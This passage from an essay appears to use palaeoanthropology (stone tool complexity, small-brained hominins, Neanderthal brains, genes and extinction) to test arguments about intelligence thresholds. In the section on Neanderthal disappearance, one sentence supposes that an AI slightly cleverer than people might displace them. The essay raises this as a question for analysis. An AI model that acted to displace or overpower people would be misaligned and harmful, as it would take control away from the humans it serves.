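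Experiments with groups of people could provide better evidence about communication. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes designs in which a fixed group makes repeated attempts at a problem and members can see how the others did. Researchers could let some groups see only finished solutions, let others talk, and give others a full record of every attempt. If performance rose steeply with the first bit of communication and then flattened, that would favor the one-time explanation, while a continued rise would support Yudkowsky's view that we are barely over the threshold. Such experiments would be far shorter than the centuries over which real technologies develop, but history is a poor substitute because new ways to communicate have usually arrived along with more people and more wealth.

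Archaeology can test whether better brains brought repeated gains. If tools became more complex each time hominin brains grew, better brains probably did bring repeated gains, which might continue beyond the human level. If tools stayed much the same while brains grew, and improved quickly only after brains had stopped growing, a threshold in culture would be a better explanation.

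## Brain size and stone tools over three million years

Over the past three million years, hominin brains roughly tripled in volume and stone tools became much harder to make. For most of that time, however, brains grew while tools changed very little. Tool complexity began to increase quickly only about 600,000 years ago. By then, some hominins already had brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, and brains were still growing.

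### From the first flakes to prepared cores

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes large flakes sharp enough for cutting, and other stones for pounding. Nobody is sure who made the tools, but one candidate is *Australopithecus afarensis*, whose brain was only a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's.

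From about 2.9 million years ago, hominins made Oldowan tools. The maker held a stone core in one hand and struck sharp flakes off it with a hammerstone. Up to 15 hominin species lived during the period when these tools were made, so archaeologists often can't tell which species made a given set. At Nyayanga in Kenya, the oldest Oldowan site, the teeth found with the tools belong to *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed genus other than our own.

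A brain a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's seems unlikely to explain why hominins took up stone flaking and chimpanzees didn't. Hands may have mattered more. Chimpanzees have short thumbs relative to their fingers, and they lack the separate muscle that humans use to bend the tip of the thumb forcefully. Walking upright also frees the hands to carry sharp stones, whereas the bonobo Kanzi carried stone flakes in his mouth.

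Handaxes appeared about 1.75 million years ago. The maker flaked a large piece of stone on both faces until it had a long cutting edge. Archaeologists group handaxes with cleavers and large flakes as Acheulean tools, and credit the early ones to *Homo erectus*. Hominins were still making handaxes roughly 300,000 years ago, more than 1.4 million years after the first ones. Corbey (2016) gives this span as about 100,000 generations, though at 25 years per generation it would be nearer 60,000.

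Key thinks the last makers of handaxes may have included early members of our own species. Judging by the averages for the early Turkana skulls and for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, brains may therefore have grown by about 80 percent while the handaxe stayed in use. Better stonework was apparently not the main advantage of larger brains. They may instead have helped hominins get meat, since butchered bones show that hominins increasingly reached the carcasses of large animals before other predators had stripped them. This fits Christiano's argument that evolution was selecting for something other than technology.

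Accounts of this period can exaggerate how little technology changed. Hominins were regularly making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago and using fire by 780,000 years ago at the latest, and the oldest surviving wooden spears are about 400,000 years old. Stoneworking changed too. In the Levallois method, the knapper shapes one face of a core by removing many small flakes, then detaches a single flake whose shape depends largely on that preparation. Levallois tools from South Africa and Kenya are around 300,000 years old, but some knappers were already planning large flakes in a similar way about 900,000 years ago. At Jaljulia in Israel, knappers struck planned flakes from handaxes. Such pieces occur at many Acheulean sites, and *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* presents them as evidence of cumulative culture.

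Even a tool tradition that barely changes must be copied reliably to survive. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins had ever lost the skill of making stone tools. Hominins could evidently preserve a simple technology for a very long time before they began to add much to it.

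### Counting the steps in a tool

Archaeologists have often judged the complexity of stone tools by intuition, which can make their arguments circular. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* proposed counting the steps in making a tool instead. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, applied this method to 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites (figures from ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*). For example, a sharpened flake from Ethiopia about 2.6 million years old took three steps to make.

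To learn how complex a tool can become without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault also counted the steps needed to make the stone tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools made by people with no knapping experience, and the products of random flaking. These baseline tools took one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

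| Period | Steps to make a tool | Compared with the baseline of 1–6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | Within it |
| 1.8 million–600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Mostly within it, slightly above at the top |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Often far above it |

(Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives 19 steps for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago, one more than the university's range allows.)

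Between the first two periods in the table, the longest sequence grew from four steps to seven. Over roughly the same time, average brain volume more than doubled between *Australopithecus afarensis* and Asian *Homo erectus*. The longest sequence then grew from seven steps to 18, while average brain volume grew by just over half to reach that of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky's impression in his 2013 paper was that tools and brain volumes both advanced at a steady or somewhat rising pace. This understates how much toolmaking sped up. The longest sequence gained three steps over 1.2 million years and then 11 over the next 600,000, about seven times the earlier rate.

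This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the longest sequence in a period depends on how many examples the period contains. The last period also includes tools that modern humans made long after their brains had stopped growing. But the rise began well before then. By about 300,000 years ago, according to Scientific American, hominins were making tools twice as complex as the ones chimpanzees use to crack nuts.

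The baseline is also evidence about brain size, because the inexperienced knappers had modern brains, about three times as large as those of *Australopithecus afarensis*, and still produced nothing more complex than early hominin tools. Like the stranded explorers, they had large brains but nobody to learn from. But the knappers had only the length of an experiment, whereas a hominin could practise for a lifetime and might go hungry without a sharp edge. One inventive hominin may therefore have been able to make some tools slightly above the baseline without learning from others.

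Stone also survives much better than wood or fibre. Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that cumulative culture might have begun earlier, with ropes, nets or wooden structures that left no trace. Paige and Perreault accept that early hominins may have had complex ways of foraging or living together that archaeologists can't detect. It is therefore safest to treat 600,000 years ago as the latest likely date for the start of cumulative culture.

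The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* argues that complexity comes less from the number of parts than from how they depend on one another. A late Acheulean knapper prepared the edge of the core before striking it. This added one element to the task but increased the number of nested levels from four to six, because the knapper had to complete a smaller task before returning to the main one.

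Researchers have studied this structure using modern replicas. *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior* reports that people use the same basic movements to make Oldowan tools and Acheulean tools in the style of about 500,000 years ago, but combine those movements in more complex ways for the Acheulean tools. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* adds chimpanzees to the comparison. Their tool use had less nested structure than human toolmaking, although on one measure of variety it differed from Acheulean but not Oldowan toolmaking. These results support a real increase in complexity, but the 500,000-year-old style came after the rise that Paige and Perreault identify, so it can't show whether the first handaxes were already so demanding.

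In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d’Errico (2025) reached a similar date by a different method. They considered 103 techniques and customs from the Palaeolithic and estimated what kind of teaching each would have needed to survive. They concluded that hominins could explain things to one another, perhaps with both gestures and speech, by at least 600,000 years ago. The estimates depend on modern archaeologists' sense of what is hard to learn. Colagè and d’Errico acknowledge this bias and try to reduce it.

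### *Homo floresiensis*

*Homo floresiensis* had a brain volume of only 380–430 ml, according to *Homo floresiensis Contextualized*, about the same as a chimpanzee's. Yet archaeologists have found many stone tools with its remains in Liang Bua, a cave on Flores, which suggests that technology did not require a large brain.

Some researchers thought the bones belonged to modern humans with a disorder such as microcephaly, which causes an abnormally small head. This became harder to believe when *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* described even smaller hominins from Mata Menge, another site on Flores, that had lived hundreds of thousands of years earlier. The Mata Menge measurements come from jaws, teeth and an arm bone, so they don't give a brain volume.

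The Liang Bua tools are about 190,000 to 50,000 years old and broadly resemble Oldowan ones. *Combined organic biomarker and use-wear analyses of stone artefacts from Liang Bua* also notes that the modern humans who later used the cave made essentially the same kinds of stone tools until 3,000 or 4,000 years ago. The main differences are that modern humans used more chert, their tools have a different gloss on the edges, and about 18 percent of their tools show exposure to fire, compared with less than 1 percent of the earlier ones. Modern humans had brains three times as large as those of the earlier toolmakers but left much the same stonework for some 40,000 years, so stone tools are very weak evidence of what their makers could have done.

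Excavators at first thought *Homo floresiensis* had hunted *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants, and cooked with fire. Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues (2026) tested both claims in *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua*. They fed a goat carcass to a Komodo dragon at Zoo Atlanta to learn what its tooth marks look like, then examined 3,155 fragments of *Stegodon* bone from the cave. Komodo dragons had mostly bitten the meatier parts, while hominins had cut bones with little meat. This suggests that the dragons usually ate first and *Homo floresiensis* scavenged what was left.

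The evidence for fire is even weaker. None of 4,240 rodent bones and teeth from the *Homo floresiensis* layers had burn marks, while about a fifth of those from a modern human layer did. One *Stegodon* rib was burnt, but it lay beside much younger sediment, and modern humans probably burned it long after the animal died. The identification of individual bite and cut marks is less certain, because the statistical models correctly classified only 74 to 85 percent of known marks.

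*Homo floresiensis* still shows that a hominin with a chimpanzee-sized brain could make and use stone flakes. But the earliest stone tools already suggested this, since their possible makers had brains hardly any larger. The claims that *H. floresiensis* hunted and used fire are now much weaker, so it is no longer a clear case of advanced technology in a small-brained species.

### *Homo naledi*

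The claims about *Homo naledi* are bolder. This species lived in South Africa between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. Its brain was about a third the size of ours, according to Live Science's *A 'landmark finding'* (2023); other estimates are somewhat larger but still under half. In 2023, Lee Berger and his team claimed that the species buried its dead in the Rising Star caves and engraved the walls. A related paper, *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene*, argued that such behaviour doesn't require a large brain.

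The team published in eLife, which posts its reviews alongside papers, and the first reviews were sceptical. According to The Daily Princetonian (2023), one reviewer wrote that a claim of engraving must meet a high standard and that this one hadn't. Two groups of outside researchers also published critical replies to the burial claim that year.

In March 2025 Berger, Makhubela and colleagues published an extensively revised version of *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*. The editors thought the case had improved. One reviewer found the evidence for burial convincing, while another called it incomplete because nobody knows for certain how the hominins got into the chamber. Hawks (2025), in *Research highlight*, described the reviews as "remarkably positive", but he is a member of the team.

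In June 2026, researchers tested tooth enamel from 20 *Homo naledi* individuals for a protein made by a gene on the Y chromosome and found it in none of them. If males and females had been equally likely to end up in the cave, the chance that all 20 were female would be about one in a million. Berger thinks that *Homo naledi* buried males and females separately. However, according to Hunt (2026) in *The most controversial fossil site in human evolution*, the researchers also consider it possible that the males' gene had mutated or disappeared. Some living men lack the gene, and if *Homo naledi* males did too, the result would not be evidence about burial. Even if all 20 individuals were female, that wouldn't show how their bodies reached the cave.

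The dispute was still open in September 2026. Kockott (2026) reports in *Inside the caves where rocks reveal the mysteries of Homo naledi* that one critic, Pickering, thinks the sediments don't support burial, while Tebogo Makhubela of Berger's team disagrees. Burial remains possible but unproven, and the case for engraving is weaker. We would learn little about technology from either, and Key notes that archaeologists have not yet connected any tools with *Homo naledi*.

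### How far size and architecture explain the record

Brain size predicts stone technology loosely at best. Large-brained hominins made both simple and complex tools, while archaeologists have not securely linked complex tools to any small-brained species. A large brain may therefore have been necessary for making complex tools, but not sufficient. However, archaeologists rarely find tools beside the bones of their makers, and if they attribute complex tools to large-brained species by default, the pattern partly reflects that assumption. Hominins in South Africa were making Levallois tools while the small-brained *Homo naledi* lived there. If *Homo naledi* made them, the claim that complex tools required a large brain would lose most of its support.

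The rise about 600,000 years ago is hard to attribute to a single cause. Brains grew faster than bodies during the last 500,000 years, a period that began shortly after the rise, so larger brains could have contributed. Brain structure was also changing. Endocasts show new features in the frontal lobes of *Homo erectus* after 1.7 million years ago, and features more like ours in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. The earlier change appears in the fossils slightly later than the first handaxes, so it may not have made them possible. Key also describes an experiment in which learning to make stone tools altered connections between the frontal and parietal lobes of modern people. Some differences in wiring may therefore result from a technology rather than cause it.

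The known tools of *Homo floresiensis* are simple, and bodily differences such as a better grip might explain why it made them and chimpanzees, whose brains are about the same size, didn't. Brain architecture once looked like a promising explanation because reconstructions of the *H. floresiensis* endocast suggested an unusually enlarged area at the front of the brain. If the species had hunted elephants and controlled fire with such a small brain, better organization would have been an obvious explanation. For *Homo naledi*, the architecture explanation will become important only if the evidence for burial or engraving holds up.

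## Neanderthal brains and skills

Neanderthals are a better test of brain architecture than *Homo floresiensis* or *Homo naledi*, because their brains were about as large as ours. They were also almost the only hominins in Europe for most of their history, so archaeologists can usually tell which European tools they made. But it is not clear that Neanderthals thought less well than modern humans.

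### Brain size after corrections

Tattersall and colleagues give brain volumes of 1,172–1,740 ml for Neanderthals and 1,285–1,775 ml for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. The two ranges mostly overlap, and the averages are only 84 ml apart. Healthy living people vary far more, from about 900 to 2,100 ml, according to *Discover*.

Neanderthals were heavily built, though, and a heavier body may need more brain to run it. The size of the correction depends on how fast brain size rises with body weight. Suppose a Neanderthal weighed 10 percent more than a modern human. If brain size rises with the 0.75 power of body weight, roughly as it does across mammals, the extra weight accounts for about 98 ml of a 1,415 ml brain. If it rises with the 0.2 power, which is closer to what biologists find among near relatives, the extra weight accounts for about 27 ml. The body weights are also estimates, often based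 on the ball at the top of the thigh bone, and only six of the 11 Neanderthals in *Did Neandertals have large brains?* had one to measure.

Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar compared the brain sizes of Neanderthals and modern humans, correcting for body size and eyesight. The Royal Society's *Neanderthal brains focussed on vision and movement* (2013) describes their study of 13 Neanderthal and 32 modern human skulls, all between 75,000 and 27,000 years old. In the skulls where they could measure eye sockets, the Neanderthals' were significantly larger. Among other primates, bigger eyes go with a bigger visual cortex, and Neanderthals had evolved in the dim light of northern latitudes. The researchers concluded that vision and body control took up more of the Neanderthal brain and left less for managing relationships. Neanderthals would then have lived in smaller groups, with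 fewer friends to help in a bad year and fewer people to preserve inventions.

Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. In *From Neanderthal Skull to Neanderthal Brain?* (Hughes, 2013), the anthropologist Trenton Holliday pointed out that eye sockets get larger as faces do and that Neanderthals had large faces, so he suspected that correcting for face size would remove the difference in socket size. Pearce answered that a larger socket still means a larger eye and therefore a larger visual cortex. The link to social life is weaker. Traynor and colleagues found that, among 18 living primate species, those with larger eye sockets tended, if anything, to live in larger groups, and that the link was not significant after correcting for neocortex size. Dunbar, Pearce and Stringer (2016), in *Response to: Traynor et al.*, complained of errors and misconceptions. Their objection has some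 merit, because their argument was about how two brains of equal size divide up their space, and a comparison across primates doesn't test that directly.

Even if the corrections are right, they may imply only a small difference in general ability. In the UK Biobank, the correlation between brain volume and test scores is 0.19. If the corrections subtract 100 ml from the average Neanderthal's brain volume, and the standard deviation is 130 ml, the expected loss is about 0.15 standard deviations in test scores, or two IQ points. This correlation comes from living people and may not apply to another kind of human, but it is the only measured one we have.

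### A longer, lower braincase

A Neanderthal braincase is long and low, while a living person's is nearly globular. Early *Homo sapiens* had long braincases too. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, compared the shapes of 20 *Homo sapiens* endocasts. The oldest, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Their volumes, around 1,400 ml, are well within today's range, but their shape is archaic. The shape became more globular over time, and only fossils younger than 35,000 years match living people.

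The parietal area and the cerebellum bulged as the shape changed. The parietal area, towards the top and back of the head, helps with attention, tool use and spatial planning. The cerebellum coordinates movement and contributes to language and working memory. A baby's braincase becomes globular within a few months around birth, while much of the brain's wiring is forming. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*, Hublin thinks the gradual change in shape parallels the gradual appearance of modern behaviour in the archaeological record.

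If Neubauer is right, brain architecture changed within our own species while brain size stayed the same. But two slow trends over the same 300,000 years will look parallel whether or not one caused the other. Neubauer writes in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* that endocasts are "mute about internal brain organization". Some of the parietal change may be a side effect of a changing skull, although *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System* also reports a real expansion of the brain's surface there. Researchers also disagree about how Neanderthal brains developed after birth. Earlier work suggested that they developed much as chimpanzee brains do and that modern humans evolved a new pattern, but *Brain development is similar in Neanderthals and modern humans* disputes this.

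Many living people have a little Neanderthal DNA, which provides another kind of evidence. Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019), in *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, linked some of it to slightly less round braincases and to the activity of genes involved in making neurons and insulating their fibres. *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* reports that people with more Neanderthal variants have more Neanderthal-like skulls, with local differences in the visual cortex and part of the parietal lobe beneath. Skull shape therefore probably reflects something about the brain, but neither result shows that people with these variants think differently.

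### The cerebellum in eight skulls

Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, tried to reconstruct Neanderthal brains from fossil skulls. They averaged brain scans of 1,185 living people, then calculated how to deform the average endocast to fit each fossil. Applying the same deformation to the average brain gave them an estimated brain with labelled regions. They tested the method by using it to estimate bonobo brains from chimpanzee brains, and it worked well. However, the method can't detect whether Neanderthal brains divided the same space differently, because every reconstruction starts from a modern human brain.

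Kochiyama and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals had a smaller cerebellum relative to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. The volumes below come from their paper, and the ratios for individual skulls are calculated from those volumes.

| Skull | Group | Cerebrum | Cerebellum | Cerebellum ÷ cerebrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 | Neanderthal | 1,304 ml | 182 ml | 0.140 |
| La Ferrassie 1 | Neanderthal | 1,268 ml | 166 ml | 0.131 |
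| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Neanderthal | 1,159 ml | 140 ml | 0.121 |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 | Neanderthal | 912 ml | 106 ml | 0.116 |
| Skhul 5 | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,053 ml | 146 ml | 0.139 |
| Qafzeh 9 | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,075 ml | 147 ml | 0.137 |
| Mladeč 1 | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,205 ml | 165 ml | 0.137 |
| Cro-Magnon 1 | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,208 ml | 156 ml | 0.129 |
| Average of 1,185 people | Living *Homo sapiens* | 1,097 ml | 149 ml | 0.136 |

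The average Neanderthal cerebellum was 149 ml, the same as in living people. It was small only relative to the cerebrum, which was larger in Neanderthals. Among the eight fossils, the Neanderthal Amud 1 has the highest ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum, and La Ferrassie 1, another Neanderthal, has a higher ratio than Cro-Magnon 1. Most of the difference between the groups therefore comes from two skulls.

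Kochiyama and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but their test pools the variation in all the groups, and living people make up over 99 percent of the sample. The four Neanderthals vary about twice as much as living people do. Using only the spread among the eight fossils, the two fossil averages are about 1.5 standard errors apart, which is not significant by the usual standard. The right side of the Neanderthal cerebellum looked especially small, and the researchers suggested that it had a weaker link to language areas on the left of the cerebrum. They warned that damage to the fossils could have produced this asymmetry.

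Among about 1,100 living people, those with a larger cerebellum for their brain size tended to score better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory. The strongest link, with attention and the ability to hold back a response, works out to a correlation of about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences between people's scores.

To judge how large the Neanderthal differences were by the standards of living people, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, used the same kind of mapping to compare brain scans from samples of Americans of European ancestry and Han Chinese. In nine of 13 regions, the two living groups differed more than Kochiyama's Neanderthals and early modern humans had. Researchers generally don't regard such differences between living populations as important in evolution. From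 the brain differences, Schoenemann and colleagues predicted that Neanderthals and their contemporaries differed in ability by at most 0.14 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 percent of the time.

Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 reconstruction, replied in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. Schoenemann and colleagues accept this in principle. But in Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, they argue that Neanderthals vanished fairly soon after modern humans arrived, which left little time for a small difference to have an effect.

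Their comparison greatly weakens the idea that skull shape reveals an inferior mind, but it doesn't establish that Neanderthal and modern minds were equal. Like the estimate from brain volume above, the figure of 0.14 depends on correlations among living people, who all have modern wiring. If Neanderthal neurons connected differently, the volumes of 13 regions might not reveal it. Researchers have looked for that kind of difference in DNA.

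### Genes that separate the two

Ancient DNA shows that very few proteins differ between all living people and all the Neanderthals sequenced so far. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, started with 37 positions where a single change alters a protein and every living person supposedly has the modern version. They searched the genes of about 455,000 people in the UK Biobank and found 103 who carried a Neanderthal-like version at one or more of 17 positions. Only 20 candidates remain, and Molz and colleagues expect the true number to be lower still. (Some changes outside this strict list are nearly universal, and many others affect when and where genes are active without altering a protein.)

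The best-known candidate is the gene *TKTL1*. Anneline Pinson and her colleagues compared its modern and Neanderthal versions, which differ by one amino acid, in lab-grown brain tissue and in animals. The modern version produced more of one type of progenitor cell and more neurons. The researchers proposed that this version helped enlarge the frontal lobe. If so, one small mutation would have given modern humans a substantially different brain, the kind of change Yudkowsky's argument about small genetic additions depends on.

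Critics of the experiments pointed out that genetic databases already contained people with the archaic version. Molz and colleagues found 62 carriers in the UK Biobank. Sixteen were men, who have no modern copy to compensate because the gene is on the X chromosome. Brain scans were available for five unrelated carriers, and the surface area and thickness of their frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the range for matched people without the variant. Four of the nine male carriers whose qualifications were compared had degrees.

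Five scans and nine sets of qualifications can't rule out a modest effect, and UK Biobank volunteers are not a random sample. Some other process might also make up for a shortage of progenitors as the brain grows. But the laboratory results implied a large reduction in the frontal lobe, which should have been visible even in a few people. Kochiyama's reconstructions are also evidence against such a reduction, since they show no difference in the surface of the frontal lobe between Neanderthals and living people.

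*NOVA1*, a gene that controls how neurons process the instructions for other proteins, has a similar history. In 2021, researchers put the archaic version into human stem cells and grew them into small clumps of brain tissue. The clumps were smaller and rougher than usual, and their neurons formed different connections. Other geneticists argued that the editing might have deleted one copy of the gene in some cells, and that this could have caused the differences instead of the archaic version. The original team disputed this. In a later experiment, mice given the modern human version made slightly different calls, and the experimenters suggested that the change had been important for language. Molz and colleagues say that link will remain speculative until someone tests the speech of people who carry the archaic version.

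A third line of work concerns how dividing cells share out their chromosomes. Three proteins involved in this process, *KIF18A*, *KNL1* and *SPAG5*, together contain six changes specific to modern humans. When researchers in Dresden and Leipzig gave mice the modern versions, the progenitors of neurons spent longer preparing to divide and made fewer mistakes with their chromosomes. Progenitors in human brain tissue with the archaic versions made more mistakes. Fewer mistakes might mean fewer abnormal neurons, but nobody has shown that this affects thinking. Five people in the UK Biobank carry all three archaic changes in *SPAG5*, and others have archaic changes in *KNL1*. All of them also have a modern copy of the gene, and Molz and colleagues did not assess their brains or abilities.

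None of these genes is now a convincing cause of a cognitive difference on its own. Many changes with small effects could still add up to such a difference, so Molz and colleagues recommend studying them together.

### What Neanderthals could make

Neanderthals made prepared-core tools by the Levallois method. So did the modern humans who lived at Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, roughly 100,000 years ago. The table above lists a cerebellum of modern proportion for both skulls from these sites. Their stone tools were still much like those of Neanderthals in the same region, so the proportionally larger cerebellum did not noticeably improve their stonework.

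Neanderthals used birch bark tar to fix stone flakes to handles, and pieces of tar from Campitello in Italy are about 200,000 years old. Tar alone is modest evidence of planning, because experimenters have shown that bark burning next to a smooth stone leaves tar that anyone can scrape off. Archaeologists had earlier seen tar as proof of careful planning because the bark has to get hot without much air. Later tar from Königsaue in Germany is stronger evidence, because its chemistry suggests that Neanderthals used a more demanding method and heated the bark underground.

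The work at Neumark-Nord in Germany is harder to explain as an accident. About 125,000 years ago, Neanderthals beside a lake there broke up the bones of at least 172 large animals, many into small fragments. In 2025 the excavators argued that the Neanderthals then boiled the fragments to extract the fat. Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* calls the site a "fat factory". No cooking vessel has survived, so the boiling is an inference from the broken bones and traces of fire. If this is correct, Neanderthals gathered carcass parts, water and fuel in one place to get food that they could not get with a stone flake alone.

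Fire-making may be much older. Hominins could have collected fire from wildfires long before they could light their own, and some archaeologists have doubted that Neanderthals ever learned to make it, because several of their French sites have few traces of fire from cold periods. In December 2025, a team working at Barnham in eastern England reported repeatedly heated clay, handaxes cracked by heat and two fragments of iron pyrite, all about 400,000 years old. Pyrite gives sparks when struck with flint and is rare in the area, so someone probably brought it there to light fires. The excavators attribute the fires to early Neanderthals, partly because a skull of similar age from Swanscombe in Kent has Neanderthal features. But no hominin bones have been found at Barnham, so another population could have lit them.

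Around 176,000 years ago, somebody broke about 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in rings in Bruniquel Cave in France, more than 300 metres from the entrance. The builders were most likely Neanderthals, the only hominins known from the region at that time. They needed light to work there, and probably cooperated. Nobody knows what the rings were for, so calling them symbolic is a guess.

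The evidence that Neanderthals wore ornaments is stronger. Eagle talons from Krapina in Croatia, about 130,000 years old, have cut marks and polish that suggest someone wore them together. The evidence that Neanderthals painted caves is more controversial. In 2018, researchers dated mineral crusts over red markings in three Spanish caves to at least 64,000 years ago, before modern humans are known to have reached Spain. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of a crust, which makes it look older than it is, and that some of the crusts may not cover the paint.

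### The dispute over inferiority

In 2014 the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the supposed failings of Neanderthals, including poor weapons, a narrow diet, small social networks and a lack of symbols or inventions. They found no good archaeological evidence for any of these failings. People had often compared Neanderthals with the modern humans who came after them in Europe, but it is fairer to compare them with modern humans who lived in Africa at the same time. According to The Scientist, Villa and Roebroeks concluded that the explanations they reviewed for why Neanderthals disappeared relied on incomplete data, and that scenarios of "cognitive inferiority" were too simple.

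This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to have found a gap, but it doesn't show that Neanderthals and modern humans were equal. So little evidence survives that a small gap could have gone undetected. The discoveries of 2025 strengthen the case for Neanderthals' technical skill. They add less to the case for their use of symbols, where many of the examples are isolated or disputed. Modern humans, by contrast, eventually left large numbers of beads and repeated the same designs across many sites. Still, a Neanderthal who wore talons presumably understood what an ornament was, so the difference in how often the two groups made ornaments could come from custom, or from Neanderthals having few strangers to impress.

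The contrast in weapons is clearer. About 54,000 years ago, modern humans at Grotte Mandrin in southern France left stone points so small that the excavators think they tipped arrows. Neanderthals hunted large animals successfully with spears, but archaeologists have no good evidence that they used bows or spear-throwers. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* counts the design of hunting weapons among the things the two groups had in common, which may be fair for much of their history but doesn't fit the bow. Still, most modern humans before 54,000 years ago apparently had no bows either, so a modern brain was not enough to produce one.

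Neanderthals' slower innovation, which critics of Villa and Roebroeks can also cite, may reflect a smaller population rather than lower individual ability. Neanderthals made broadly similar kinds of stone tools for some 200,000 years, while later modern humans replaced theirs much more often. But Neanderthals lived more sparsely than modern humans in Africa. A population a fifth as large, with equally inventive members, would produce about a fifth as many inventions and would probably lose more of them. Researchers don't know the two population sizes well enough to correct for them, so they can't infer a difference in individual ability from the innovation rate.

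A modest cognitive difference between Neanderthals and modern humans is plausible, but nobody has shown that one existed. Their brains differed in shape and their genomes encoded a few different proteins, and either could have affected thought. But so far, the predicted effects of brain shape are tiny, studies of the best-known gene have not shown a large effect in living people, and differences in population or culture could explain the differences in tools.

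## Why Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans settled in Europe. Any difference between the two species' brains seems to have been small. To conclude from this that a slight cognitive edge is enough for a decisive advantage, we would have to show that modern humans caused the disappearance, that they did so through some advantage over Neanderthals, and that this advantage was cognitive. If all three are true, an AI only slightly cleverer than people might be able to displace them.

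### Early arrivals that came to nothing

*Homo sapiens* reached Neanderthal territory long before taking it over. Part of a skull from Apidima Cave in Greece is about 210,000 years old. The researchers who described it assign it to early *Homo sapiens*, but some specialists doubt this. Another skull from the same cave, about 40,000 years younger, is Neanderthal. In the Levant, modern humans left remains as early as 120,000 years ago (Kolodny and Feldman 2017, *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*), yet Neanderthals were living there some 60,000 years later.

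Neanderthals apparently absorbed some of these early visitors, who left genes behind. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, cite evidence that Neanderthals got their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to children, from an early modern human group. Y chromosomes support the same conclusion.

If a modern human brain gave a decisive advantage, that advantage took a very long time to have any effect. One possible explanation is that the brain was still changing, since the braincases of early *Homo sapiens* were not yet fully round. But richer culture or a growing African population would explain the delay just as well.

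Even much later groups of modern humans sometimes failed to establish themselves. The group at Grotte Mandrin 54,000 years ago stayed only briefly, and Neanderthals then used the cave again. A group that lived at Ranis in Germany around 45,000 years ago has no known living descendants.

The final replacement was faster, but it still took thousands of years. Modern humans were in northwestern Europe from around 47,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* describes a gradual replacement between about 42,000 and 40,000 years ago, with Neanderthals surviving in southern Iberia until perhaps 36,000 years ago. Late dates can be too young, because a little modern carbon makes an old bone look younger. Fotiadou and colleagues think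 varnish did this to a Neanderthal bone from Goyet in Belgium, which had seemed to be only about 37,000 years old.

In December 2024, two teams of geneticists published dates for the interbreeding that gave people outside Africa their Neanderthal DNA. One team used genomes from Ranis and from a related woman found at Zlatý kůň in Czechia, and dated it to between about 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. The other team compared genomes of ancient and living people and concluded that the interbreeding lasted from about 50,500 to 43,500 years ago.

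### How small an edge would be enough

Suppose that modern humans and Neanderthals lived on the same land, and that the number of modern humans grew slightly faster. If *d* is the difference in growth per generation, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals is multiplied by 1 + *d* each time. Going from equal numbers to 99 to 1 then takes

ln(99) ÷ ln(1 + *d*) generations.

Newcomers usually start out rare, and growing from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population takes twice as long. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

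| Growth difference per generation | Generations from 50% to 99% | Years from 50% to 99% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 4,600 | 115,000 | 230,000 |
| 1% | About 460 | 11,500 | 23,000 |
| 2% | About 230 | 5,800 | 11,600 |
| 5% | About 94 | 2,350 | 4,700 |

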